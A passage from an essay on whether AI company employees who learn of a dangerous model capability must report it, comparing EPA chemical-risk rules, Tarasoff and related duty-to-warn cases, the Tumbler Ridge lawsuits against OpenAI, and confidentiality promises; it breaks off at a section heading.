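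EPA's guidance explains what counts as adequately informing it. Companies had asked for an exemption for anything they reported to any federal, state or local authority, and EPA mostly refused. It exempted reports to states that run a programme on its behalf, but said that other state reports might not bring it important information in time. It also refused to count a report about a contaminated product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, because that body looks only at consumer safety and could not deal with risks in a factory or a river. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that told a cybersecurity agency about a model that also helps with biological weapons, because that agency might be unable to act on the biological danger.

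Some of the guidance does take into account what a report adds. A company need not report information that comes entirely from scientific publications or the news, or that only confirms a well-established harm. The comparison with what is already known is quite detailed and includes the dose and the severity of the effect. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a page of questions and answers, gives the example of blood tests on people exposed to a chemical already known to be seriously toxic. The company need not report levels within the range recorded by a national health survey, but it must report results that show a level of exposure EPA did not know about.

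Applied to AI, this would mean a company couldn't stay silent about a much stronger capability just because everyone knows AI models can help with biology.

EPA's exemption for information in the news depends on who should report as well as on whether another report would help. Someone who reads a newspaper article about another company's research usually can't judge the risk without the study behind it, so the duty to report belongs to the company that did the research.

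### Who counts as knowing

EPA partly addresses the problem of people who avoid finding out. Section 8(e) does not require companies to search for information, and Kahan (1978), in *Reporting Substantial Risks Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act*, thought that someone who only vaguely remembered an old report did not have to search the files for it. But EPA treats people as knowing whatever a prudent person in their position could reasonably be expected to know, and it says that neither negligence nor intentional avoidance is an excuse. This is close to Lord's idea of being in a position to know. The manager with the unopened report has obtained the information, but a company that never ran the test probably has not, so the law still gives some advantage to those who don't look.

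Under the guidance, a company obtains information when any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance of that information" obtains it. Lawyers and philosophers seem to have arrived at nearly the same condition. The company would not count as knowing the virology score if only the web designer had seen it, but it would if the evaluator had.

Employees who can appreciate the information also have their own duty to report it. Kahan recounts that EPA first wanted to make all of them responsible for reporting, but softened this after hostile comments from industry. An employee can now meet the duty by reporting inside the company, but only if the company has set up and publicised a procedure for it. The company must then tell the employee in writing whether it passed the report to EPA and, if it did not, that the employee has a legally protected right to go to EPA directly.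 The officials in charge of the company's reporting remain personally liable whether or not it has such a procedure.

The written reply is probably the best feature of the scheme, because it lets the employee know whether the agency has been told. An evaluator at an AI company who hands in a worrying result and hears nothing back is much less able to judge whether she still needs to tell anyone.

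Section 8(e) has no exemption for research and development, according to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*, so an equivalent rule for AI could cover models that a company uses only internally. But independent laboratories and consultants have no duty under the section, because they don't make or sell the chemical. Their clients do the reporting. An outside evaluator of AI models would likewise have no duty to report a danger, even if she had found it herself.

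People without a duty to report can still send EPA what they know. It has accepted voluntary reports since 1977 from unions, academics and private citizens, as well as from companies unsure whether their information qualifies. Some companies were very cautious from the beginning. Kahan describes one that filed a notice about an allergic reaction in a single worker who had handled many other chemicals, and EPA decided to do nothing. Filings like this are a drawback of penalising silence, which in 1978 could cost a company $25,000 a day.

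### Consumer products and nuclear suppliers

Congress had used the exception before it applied it to chemicals. Kahan traces section 8(e) to two earlier laws, on vehicle safety and on consumer products. The vehicle law of 1966 required manufacturers to notify buyers about defects. The consumer product law is the closer model, because it requires the information to go to a government agency and excuses those who know that the agency has it.

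Under the current consumer rule, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2023) describes it, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report a defect that "could create" a substantial hazard, or a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, unless they have actual knowledge that the Commission has been adequately informed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2014) states the same exception in a separate rule. The exception is more useful because the duty covers so many businesses. If a cot has a dangerous catch, its manufacturer and hundreds of shops may all find out about it, and the Commission has little use for hundreds of identical reports. A shop that has seen proof of the manufacturer's report can stay silent, but assuming that the manufacturer must have reported is not enough.

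Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations, directors and responsible officers of firms that run nuclear facilities or supply parts for them must report information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. The same exception applies if they have actual knowledge that the NRC already knows. The statute behind the rule, as reproduced by Virginia Tech, imposes a civil penalty on a person who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give notice. An officer who wrongly but sincerely believed that the NRC already knew would therefore still have to report, but he might escape the penalty if he did not realise this.

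None of these laws covers AI models as such. Even if they did, their exception would seldom help an AI company at the moment, because there is a major gap between what the companies and governments understand about the technology, according to a commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI. Still, the laws show that an additive exception can work without making the duty ineffective, if the person claiming it must know that the information has arrived.

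### When the facts are already public

Suppose a newspaper reports a rumour that the new model can help with pathogens. The regulator has seen many such rumours and still puts the probability that this one is true at 10%. The evaluator then confirms it under her own name. She gives the regulator no new details, but on the earlier figures her confirmation raises the regulator's estimate to 31%, which delays the release.

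This looks like a counterexample to the additive view, since she had a duty to repeat something public. A defender can fairly reply that she added evidence for the newspaper's claim. The same is true of a former employee who says publicly what critics have said for years. When Jeffrey Wigand, once head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, spoke on American television in 1996, the US Surgeon General had called nicotine addictive years earlier. Wigand added an insider's account of what the company knew.

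So the defender has to say that the duty depends on whether the recipient has good grounds for believing the fact, not on whether the fact has appeared somewhere. EPA's exemptions are mostly consistent with this. They cover information that a company obtained entirely from public sources, which would not include the evaluator's test results. A rumour also doesn't make a harm "well-established", so a company whose own study supports a rumour could not claim that the study merely confirms a well-established harm.

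This means "it's already public" excuses an insider much less often than it excuses anyone else. Many people had already heard the general worry behind the public warnings that some AI company staff gave in 2026, so those warnings added something only if the speaker's position gave outsiders new grounds to believe that worry. Someone who has watched the tests adds more than someone who has only read the same articles as everybody else, even if both work at the company.

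The excuse that a disclosure would add little becomes stronger with time. If insiders are only a few months ahead, as the Redwood estimate suggests, many disclosures that would add a great deal in March will add little by September. This is a reason to disclose early, though an insider who wants to avoid trouble could use it to justify waiting.

### When anyone could tell

The problem is harder when several insiders know the same thing. Suppose the regulator starts at 10%, and two evaluators each report independent results. The regulator delays the release, but would have done so after either report alone, so neither report made a difference given the other. If each evaluator had a duty only when her own report changed the decision, neither had a duty, even though the dangerous model would have been released if both had stayed silent.

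Derek Parfit discussed this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics. In one example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. The man would still have died if only one of them had fired, so it seems that neither has harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. Similarly, people can have a duty to do something because it belongs to a set of acts that together bring a benefit.

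He also considered contributions too small to notice. Many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and as many people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will supply all the men. Each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop. A donor would be wrong to conclude that her pint doesn't matter, because if every donor reasoned that way, the men would get nothing.

Knowledge inside an AI company can be spread out in this way. Suppose fifteen employees each hold one independent clue that is only 1.2 times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. If a regulator initially puts the probability of danger at 2%, one clue raises it to 2.4%, which nobody would act on. All fifteen raise it to about 24% and fourteen raise it to about 21%, either of which is enough to delay the release. So each clue makes almost no difference alone, and the last is not needed once the regulator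 has the other fourteen. An additive view that looked at one clue at a time would therefore free all fifteen employees from a duty to disclose.

Parfit also has a case that helps the defender. Four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift. One of the four could instead save ten other people alone, and a fifth person is ready to take his place. Parfit thinks the fourth person should leave to save the ten, because the miners will be saved either way. So it does matter what other people will do. An evaluator who knows that two colleagues have convinced the regulator may well have something better to do than write a third report. But this applies only if the colleagues really have convinced the regulator and the evaluator knows it.

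### The volunteer's dilemma

Insiders usually don't know what the others will do. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 in a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of N people chooses whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everybody gets a benefit *b*, but each volunteer loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything. Here volunteering means reporting, and *b* is the value each insider places on the warning getting through.

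Someone who reports gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who stays silent gets *b*, unless all the others stay silent too. Let *q* be the probability that any one insider stays silent. The insiders are indifferent between reporting and silence when the chance that all the others stay silent equals the cost divided by the benefit:

q^(N−1) = c/b

This is the game's equilibrium when everyone uses the same strategy, which means that nobody can do better by changing hers alone. Nobody reports if all N stay silent, which has probability q^N. So

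chance that nobody reports = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose the cost is a fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2). With two insiders, each reports with probability 80%, and the chance that nobody reports is 0.2², or 4%. With ten insiders, each reports with probability of about 16%, and the chance that nobody reports rises to about 17%. That chance approaches 20% as the number of insiders grows. In this model, the regulator is worse off with ten insiders than with two, because each is more likely to leave the reporting to others.

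The game is a fair picture of what could go wrong with the nobody-else version, particularly for insiders who ask only whether somebody else will tell. It is less reliable as a forecast. In a laboratory test published in 2017, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as the groups grew, whereas the theory predicts it should rise. Losing a few dollars is also very different from losing a career, so the experiment doesn't settle how AI company staff would behave.

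A defender of the additive view can reasonably reply that Diekmann's players are looking after their own payoffs, whereas a duty concerns other people. At the equilibrium, each insider faces a 20% chance that all the others will stay silent, whether there are two insiders or ten. If thousands of lives depend on the warning, a 20% chance of being the only person who gives it is easily enough to create a duty, even if reporting means losing a job. So on an additive view that counts chances, each insider should report unless silence from all the others is very unlikely. Silence from everyone can become that unlikely even if some insiders don't report. If ten insiders each report with a probability of only one half, the chance that nobody reports is about one in a thousand.

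Another reply is that insiders can often talk to each other. The people in Diekmann's game choose at the same time, without knowing what the others will do, but ten evaluators in one office can agree that one of them will write to the regulator and show the others the acknowledgement. The group then has a duty to make sure that someone tells the regulator, and the other nine can do their part by checking that the letter was received. Sending one letter is also safer than sending ten if each extra account of a dangerous capability makes a leak more likely.

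The strongest reply is that the statutes excuse a person only if she actually knows that the agency has been told. Assuming that others have told it, or will, is not enough. All ten insiders therefore remain bound until one of them reports and the others learn that she has. Where the legal penalty for silence is also worse than the consequences of reporting, the dilemma disappears, because each insider does better to report whatever the others do.

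This reply saves the additive view by making it much narrower. Knowledge now binds an insider unless she knows that the recipient already has what she could tell them, including how strong the capability is and good grounds for believing it. She may therefore have to send a report that turns out to add nothing, which the original view did not require. This seems to be the most defensible form of the view. It is demanding for staff in companies that keep their teams apart, where an evaluator may have no way to find out whether anyone has told the regulator. If she asks and gets no answer, she is still bound, because she still doesn't know.

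## How far does a physician's duty to warn apply to AI company staff?

The safety statutes bind only the businesses they name. Everyone else falls under the ordinary law of negligence, which starts from the rule that a bystander owes a stranger no warning, however easy it would be to give one. *Informed Bystanders' Duty to Warn* (Gilat Bachar, 2024) illustrates this "no-duty" rule with an 1898 New Hampshire case. A boy hurt his hand while visiting the mill where his older brother worked. A manager had asked him to leave, but the boy knew no English and stayed. The court found for the mill and gave the example of a man who sees a two-year-old on a railway track as a train approaches and could pick the child up in complete safety. If he doesn't, he has failed in a moral obligation but owes no damages.

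Judges usually defend the rule by saying that failing to prevent an injury is different from causing one. Bachar points out that most moral philosophers think people have a duty to rescue someone when it is safe and easy. In Germany, a person who fails to help in an emergency can go to prison for up to a year. American courts have kept the rule but made exceptions.

One exception covers people who create a danger without being at fault. Bachar cites a 1942 case in which an Indiana court imposed a duty on a store after its escalator injured a child's hand, although the store had not been careless. An AI company that trains a model and later finds that it can help with pathogens is in a similar position. It created the danger before it knew about it, so it would have trouble claiming to be a bystander. The evaluator who tested the model is much closer to a bystander, since she neither built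 it nor decides whether to release it. If any exception applies to her, it is probably the one for people who have a special relationship with the dangerous party or the person in danger.

### The Tarasoff case

*Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), decided by the Supreme Court of California, arose from a killing in Berkeley. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the university's hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be hospitalised for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to detain him. Officers detained him, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her.

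Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, had Moore's notes destroyed and ordered that nobody take further steps to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share a flat with him near her home. On 27 October, shortly after she returned, Poddar killed her.

These are her parents' allegations. A lower court had dismissed their case, but the Supreme Court held that they could sue the therapists for failing to warn. It only had to decide whether they could sue, so it never found that anybody had been negligent. A therapist must use reasonable care to protect someone if he determines, or by the standards of his profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to that person.

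In its first ruling, in 1974, the court described the duty as one to warn. Mental health professionals were alarmed and asked for a rehearing. The 1976 ruling made it a duty to protect, which may require telling the victim, telling somebody likely to pass the message on, notifying the police, or doing whatever else is reasonable. A warning may therefore be insufficient, or unnecessary if something else would keep the victim safe. Moore had told the police, but the court did not treat that as enough to end the case.

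The court based an exception to the no-duty rule on the relationship between therapist and patient. It drew on older decisions that had held doctors liable for failing to diagnose a contagious disease, or for failing to warn the patient's family about it. Knowing about the danger was not enough to create a duty. Moore had also told the campus police, but the court held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no such relationship with her or Poddar.

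The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that therapists can't predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The court answered that a therapist needs only the skill and care that members of his profession ordinarily have, and that a wrong prediction does not prove negligence. It had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could lock someone up as a dangerous sex offender. But a warning deprives nobody of liberty, so the court thought it reasonable to accept some unnecessary warnings in order to save lives. That supports the view that the evaluator needs less evidence for a confidential report than for a more drastic step. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for failing to predict violence, because he doubted that the profession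 had any reliable standard for predicting it.

The therapists also argued that patients would stop confiding in them. The court replied that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", but it told therapists to disclose confidences only when necessary, and discreetly.

Powelson overruled Moore much as a manager might overrule the evaluator. The court held Moore immune from any claim that he should have fought harder to have Poddar confined, and called a duty to prevail over one's superior "rather onerous". But it let the parents pursue claims against both men for failing to warn. Powelson's order had been about detention, so the court did not have to say what Moore should have done if Powelson had told him not to warn anyone.

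### When nobody can name the victim

Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court refused to extend the duty. The county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened any particular child. According to Bachar, it also thought that general warnings would be hard to give and would do little for safety if authorities repeated them often.

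California turned the Tarasoff rule into a statute in 1985, which applies only when a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In 2013 the legislature changed the wording from a duty to "warn and protect" to a duty to "protect". The law professor Anat Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, explains that therapists meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police, so in practice they still protect mostly by warning. She counts 29 states where therapists must warn or protect, 17 where they may, and four with no such rule.

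States also disagree about who counts as a victim. Bachar reports that courts in Michigan, Vermont and New Jersey require a readily identifiable victim, that Connecticut and Delaware have extended the duty to identifiable groups, and that Wisconsin and North Carolina protect foreseeable victims even if nobody has specifically threatened them. A federal court read Nebraska law as broadly in 1980, but the legislature later restored the limit to identifiable victims. Courts have generally refused to impose a duty to warn on lawyers or clergy, who also hear confidences about danger.

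In a few medical cases, the danger was a disease and nobody intended harm. In *Bradshaw v. Daniel* (1993), a Tennessee man died of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease, and his wife died of it days later. He could not have infected her, but people who live together are often exposed to the same ticks. The state's supreme court held that his doctor had a duty to warn her. In *Safer v. Estate of Pack* (1996), a surgeon had treated a man for an inherited form of bowel cancer, which the man's young daughter went on to develop as an adult. A New Jersey appeal court held that the surgeon had a duty to take reasonable steps to warn those at risk of inheriting the disease, including the daughter.

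The English case *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020) recognised a more limited duty. Doctors knew that a man had Huntington's disease, which each of his children had a 50% chance of inheriting. He refused to let the doctors tell his pregnant daughter. The High Court held that they owed her a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his confidentiality. It found that they had not breached this duty, and her claim failed.

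Like the doctors in these three cases, the evaluator knows a fact about the world rather than somebody's violent plans. But each doctor could have named the person to warn, whereas anyone might be a victim of a biological weapon. The evaluator would therefore have no duty under the California rule.

The practical worry in *Thompson* concerned warnings to the public, so it applies less strongly to an evaluator, who can write to one government office whose job is to protect everyone. The Alameda parents could have done little except keep their children indoors indefinitely, but biosecurity officials might be able to delay a release or prepare a treatment.

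### Do these laws save lives?

*Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, estimates the effect of warning laws on homicide. States adopted these laws at different times and in different forms, so he could compare changes in homicide rates between states that had just adopted one and states that had not. Laws that required therapists to warn were associated with about 5% more homicides. Edwards suggests that some violent people go without help, either because they avoid treatment or because therapists avoid patients who might get them sued.

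This mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. It would mean that the laws caused about one in every 21 killings in those states. Therapists in other states may also have behaved as if the law applied to them. Bachar quotes a 1984 survey by Daniel Givelber and colleagues in which most therapists, even outside California, believed that *Tarasoff* governed their profession. That should have made any difference between states smaller and harder to detect. States also did not adopt the laws at random, and homicide rates rose and fell for many other reasons in those decades.

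Even if Edwards is right, only part of his finding applies to capability evaluations. Patients may skip therapy because the therapist might report them, and this has no equivalent in testing a model. But a therapist who turns away risky patients is comparable to a company that avoids running the biology tests.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its automated system flagged her conversations. The company has said it considered alerting the police but did not, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). She later opened a second account.

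How OpenAI reached that decision is in dispute. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' claim that a safety team recommended sending the chats to the police and that the company's leaders vetoed this. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police, which according to Lior required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. In a statement quoted in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that politics or public relations played any part.

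If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers were in a similar position to Moore, since both had judged someone dangerous and both had superiors who decided to do nothing more. But Moore had already called the police, and he could have found out whom to warn. The reviewers may have had no particular victim in mind. OpenAI has told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

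That claim comes from a filing of 18 November 2026, described in Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). In it, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the 41 suits before her, brought by victims' families, survivors, the school district and the province. The company argued that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and that it had no duty to tell the police because neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

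The last argument is strong against a claim under California's statute, which covers only psychotherapists. It is weaker against a claim based on *Tarasoff*, where the court treated therapy as one of several special relationships. The court relied partly on a decision against a federal agency that had placed a dangerous patient on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's background. The plaintiffs still have to show that a company has a comparable relationship with one customer among hundreds of millions. Bryan Choi, a law professor quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, thinks no such relationship exists under current law.

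The judge is due to hear argument on 17 December about whether the case belongs in Canada and whether to unseal court records. For now it is hard to tell how clear the warning signs were. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has called the threats "explicit", while OpenAI wants the full chat history kept sealed, saying its release could harm the Canadian police investigation. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that the company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

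OpenAI has changed its policy. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the authorities and that the company committed to notifying them of credible threats. Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* reports that the company also said it had improved how it assesses and escalates threats and how it detects banned users who return. Another exception to the no-duty rule covers people who volunteer to help and then fail to follow through, and future plaintiffs could argue that a company which promises to report threats has volunteered.

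### Lior's proposal for AI companies

Lior wants courts to recognise a narrow duty on AI companies to warn or protect. In a shorter article, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026), she proposes that the duty apply only when an automated system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case. Depending on the danger, the company might restrict the account, or alert the police or an emergency contact. She thinks this duty is in one respect easier to justify than a therapist's, because technology companies owe their users much less confidentiality.

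She takes the objections seriously. Company reviewers are not clinicians, and even clinicians predict violence badly. The number of users makes the problem of wrong predictions much worse. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning an attack. If flagging and review catch 40 of them but also wrongly pick out one in every 100,000 other users, the company would report about 5,000 harmless people along with the 40 dangerous ones. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher quoted by TechCentral.ie, says current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He would look for patterns across many sessions instead of judging single statements.

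A duty that starts with human review also gives companies a reason not to review flagged accounts. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, but one of her own examples shows that this might be difficult. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son killed himself, and that the company never restricted it. If nobody at Google had read the flags, the duty she proposes would not have applied. It would be better to start the duty when a reasonable company would have had someone review the account, just as *Tarasoff* covered dangers that a therapist should have recognised.

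OpenAI is also defending a separate set of cases about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI cannot make quite the same argument about Tumbler Ridge, where it had looked at the account and closed it.

### A dangerous user and a dangerous capability

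The Tumbler Ridge suits concern what OpenAI's reviewers knew about a user. What she wrote would have been just as alarming in a letter, and the reviewers learned nothing new from it about what ChatGPT could do. The evaluator, by contrast, knows what a model can do but has no idea who might misuse it.

| | Therapist with a violent patient | Reviewer reading a violent user's chats | Evaluator who finds a dangerous capability |
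|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | A known patient | The person behind an account | A model, in the hands of whoever misuses it |
| People at risk | Often one person | Often unclear | Potentially anyone |
| Can anyone name the victims? | Often | Sometimes | No |
| Relationship | Treatment | Company and customer | Tester and her employer's product |
| Whom confidentiality protects | The patient | The user | Mainly the company |
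| Standard of judgement | The ordinary skill of the profession | The company's own threshold | The company's own threshold |
| Licensing body | Yes | No | No |
| Who could act on a warning | The victim and the police | The police | Health and security officials, or a regulator |

The comparison is strongest on the points that made *Tarasoff* persuasive. The physician, the therapist and the AI company employee each know something that the people at risk don't know and can't easily find out. A warning could save lives, and waiting for certainty might mean waiting until someone has died.

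In one respect, the evaluator has a stronger case for speaking than the therapist does. The main argument against the Tarasoff duty was that patients would stop talking to their therapists, which would hurt both the patients and the people they might attack. A capability evaluation doesn't depend on anyone confiding in the evaluator. The secret belongs mainly to a company, whose reasons for keeping it may be good but are mostly commercial. If the evaluator raises a false alarm, her company may lose money on a delayed release, whereas a reviewer's false alarm may send armed police to a novelist's home.

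The evaluator's prediction also differs from the therapist's, which is about what one patient will do. The evaluator measures what a model can do, and other testers can repeat her work. She then has to guess how the model's users will behave, but only as a group. If there were fifty would-be attackers among 500 million users, she wouldn't have to identify them, which would be very hard. She would only need some reason to think that they exist and that the model would help them. That guess could still be badly wrong, since very few people have ever tried to make a biological weapon.

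Whether the evaluator has the right kind of relationship depends on why therapists have a duty to warn. Bachar notes that *Tarasoff* can be read as basing the duty on either the therapist's responsibility to control the patient or the reliable information the patient provides. If the duty rests on control, it belongs to the company, which has far more power over its model than Moore had over an outpatient, while the evaluator has almost none. If it rests on reliable information, the evaluator may be better placed to warn than anyone else at the company.

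The comparison is weakest on the standard for assessing professional judgement. A court can ask other psychologists what a competent one would have concluded about Poddar. Capability evaluation is a new occupation with no licence, required training or disciplinary board, although some evaluators are engineers whose professional codes cover public safety. Chinmayi Sharma, another law professor quoted by TechCentral.ie, says AI companies in general lack both the therapist's training in assessing threats and the professional accountability. Justice Mosk's question of which standards should apply would be harder to answer for an evaluator than it was for a psychologist in 1976.

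An evaluator's result can also change what a reviewer should do. Suppose a user keeps asking how to grow a particular pathogen. The reviewer might just close the account if the model can offer only what is in a library book. But the same questions look much more urgent if evaluators have just found that the model can help a novice past the hardest step. A company that keeps the two teams apart could have a dangerous user and a dangerous capability without anyone knowing about both.

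### Reporting a bad doctor or a bad drug

Doctors have other duties to report danger, and some are closer to the evaluator's situation than *Tarasoff* is. A doctor who suspects that a drug harms people is worried about a product, usually can't name the future victims, and would report to a regulator or the manufacturer. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the makers of thalidomide, a sedative, that he suspected it of causing severe birth defects. The company withdrew it from sale in Germany within two weeks, after a newspaper reported his suspicions. Lenz had no special relationship with the women who would otherwise have taken the drug, and he didn't need to know who they were.

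American law now makes institutions responsible for most of this reporting. Drug manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about serious unexpected side effects, and hospitals must report deaths that a medical device may have caused, but individual doctors can choose whether to report. The chemical safety rules similarly let employees meet their duty through a company procedure. The drug comparison is still imperfect, because Lenz could count babies who had already been injured, while an evaluator wants to warn people before there are any victims.

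If the evaluator worries that her managers are about to release a model they should hold back, her position is more like that of a doctor with an unsafe colleague. Catherine DesRoches and colleagues published a survey of American doctors in JAMA in 2010, with 1,891 respondents. Only 64% agreed that doctors should report colleagues who are impaired or otherwise incompetent. Seventeen per cent had direct personal knowledge of an incompetent colleague where they worked, and 67% of those had reported the person.

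About a third of the doctors who knew had said nothing, even though medicine has licensing boards, ethical codes and long practice in handling complaints. The true share may be higher, since people don't like to admit to silence, even in a survey. The most common reason for doing nothing was a belief that someone else was taking care of the problem, followed by a belief that nothing would happen as a result of reporting, and then fear of retribution. Doctors who gave the first two reasons were applying the nobody-else and changed-decision versions of the additive view, apparently without checking whether a colleague had reported.

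AI staff might be better or worse than doctors at reporting dangers. Many joined their companies because they worry about dangerous AI, which should make them more willing to speak up. But a doctor who reports a surgeon can leave the investigation to a board that can suspend the surgeon's licence. AI companies aren't licensed, so no board has that power over them, and an evaluator who reports a danger may be reporting the people who decide her pay.

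The product and colleague comparisons are better guides than *Tarasoff* to whom she should tell. They point to a safety office or regulator, and they don't require her to name a victim. *Tarasoff* is still useful as an example of a court imposing a duty on people who had caused no harm themselves and had promised to keep a secret.

### Bachar's informed bystanders

Bachar would extend the duty to warn well beyond medicine. Her "informed bystander" is a person or organisation with credible non-public information about likely harm to future victims. A typical example is an employer that got rid of a man for sexual abuse and says nothing to his next employer. She argues that courts since *Tarasoff* have implicitly considered four factors: expertise, certainty, cost, and a position of power or special capacity to warn.

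She would drop the expertise requirement, so that anyone with credible knowledge could have a duty to warn. She thinks the case for a duty is stronger outside the professions, because a warning from someone who isn't a therapist doesn't damage trust in therapists. Her bystander also doesn't have to know which individual is at risk, so the evaluator would avoid the obstacle that *Thompson* would otherwise present.

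Bachar proposes two ways for courts to impose a legal duty to warn. The bolder one reverses the no-duty rule, so that people would have to warn unless the situation called for an exception. The other keeps the rule but treats some informed bystanders as having a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victims. Even then, she limits the legal duty to "implicated" bystanders, such as a former employer or a spouse, whose position or relationship makes them specially able to warn. She thinks extending it to others, such as colleagues, might expose an ill-defined group of people to lawsuits. Those others may still have a moral duty to warn, which the law could make easier to fulfil.

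This distinction works quite well inside an AI company. The company is clearly implicated, and so, probably, is a head of safety who can delay a release, but a web designer who glimpsed a virology score on a shared screen is not. The evaluator is harder to place because she is a colleague by job title, but she produced the information, and on Davis's view her work may contribute to whatever the company does with it. It seems right to give her a moral duty to make sure the result reaches someone who can act on it, and to give the company the legal duty and the liability for damages. Otherwise, staff who run the tests would face a legal risk that staff who avoid the results would not.

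Going public fits Bachar's cost factor badly and a confidential report fits it better, because she has in mind warnings that burden the bystander little compared with the harm to the victim. Her way of handling uncertainty doesn't transfer well either. In the harder cases she would concentrate on repeated wrongdoing, because a man who has abused several people is more likely to do it again. A new model has no such record, and nobody would want to wait for a second biological attack before a duty to warn applied.

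Her suggestion of a system modelled on the National Practitioner Data Bank is more useful. The Data Bank is a confidential American register of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions that hospitals must check before they let a doctor practise. A similar register for AI could hold the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, visible to government biosecurity staff but not to rivals. A receipt for each result would serve the same purpose as the written reply under the chemical rules.

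## Does a promise of confidentiality cancel the duty?

The evaluator almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement before her first test, and it covers nearly everything she learns at work. If she discloses the pathogen result to anyone outside the organisation, her managers can accuse her of breaking her word. Their complaint would have some merit, because the promise does more good than a worried employee is likely to notice.

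### What the promise is good for

An employee who accepts a job at an AI company voluntarily agrees to keep secrets in return for a salary and access to models that few people have seen. The company gives her that access because she agreed. Philosophers disagree about why her promise binds her, and Scanlon's *Promising* (1998) describes the dispute. Some appeal to a duty to follow the rules of a useful social practice, while others think that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. A leak could be wrong for both reasons, since the company relied on her word and companies would show their staff less if such promises meant little.

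Confidentiality also lets colleagues speak openly. An engineer who suspects that a safeguard is failing is more likely to put this in writing if the memo won't end up in a newspaper. Outsiders can benefit too. METR would probably not have seen internal data on the speed of Anthropic's research if it had refused to let Anthropic remove details from the published report.

Confidentiality also protects the company's property. A training method may have taken years and a great deal of money to develop, and a rival could get it for free from a talkative employee. Confidentiality about security protects the public too, so even people who dislike AI companies should want them to keep quiet about the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

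The last argument concerns what happens if every employee judges alone. Suppose 100 employees know the method behind a dangerous capability, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly deciding that the public ought to have it. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

In the volunteer's dilemma, the danger was that nobody would speak. Here one mistaken person can cause harm by publishing, so it makes sense for all 100 to promise to leave the decision to somebody who has more information.

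This is a good argument for not discussing methods in public. It is a much weaker argument against a confidential report, where a false alarm does little harm. There is also some evidence that staff don't rush to report problems outside their organisation. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards for useful tips about breaches of securities law. Three-quarters of the people it rewarded had first tried to deal with the problem internally. But the SEC rewards only people whose tips prove useful, so the figure is weak evidence about people who raise false alarms.

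### Which reasons does a promise exclude?

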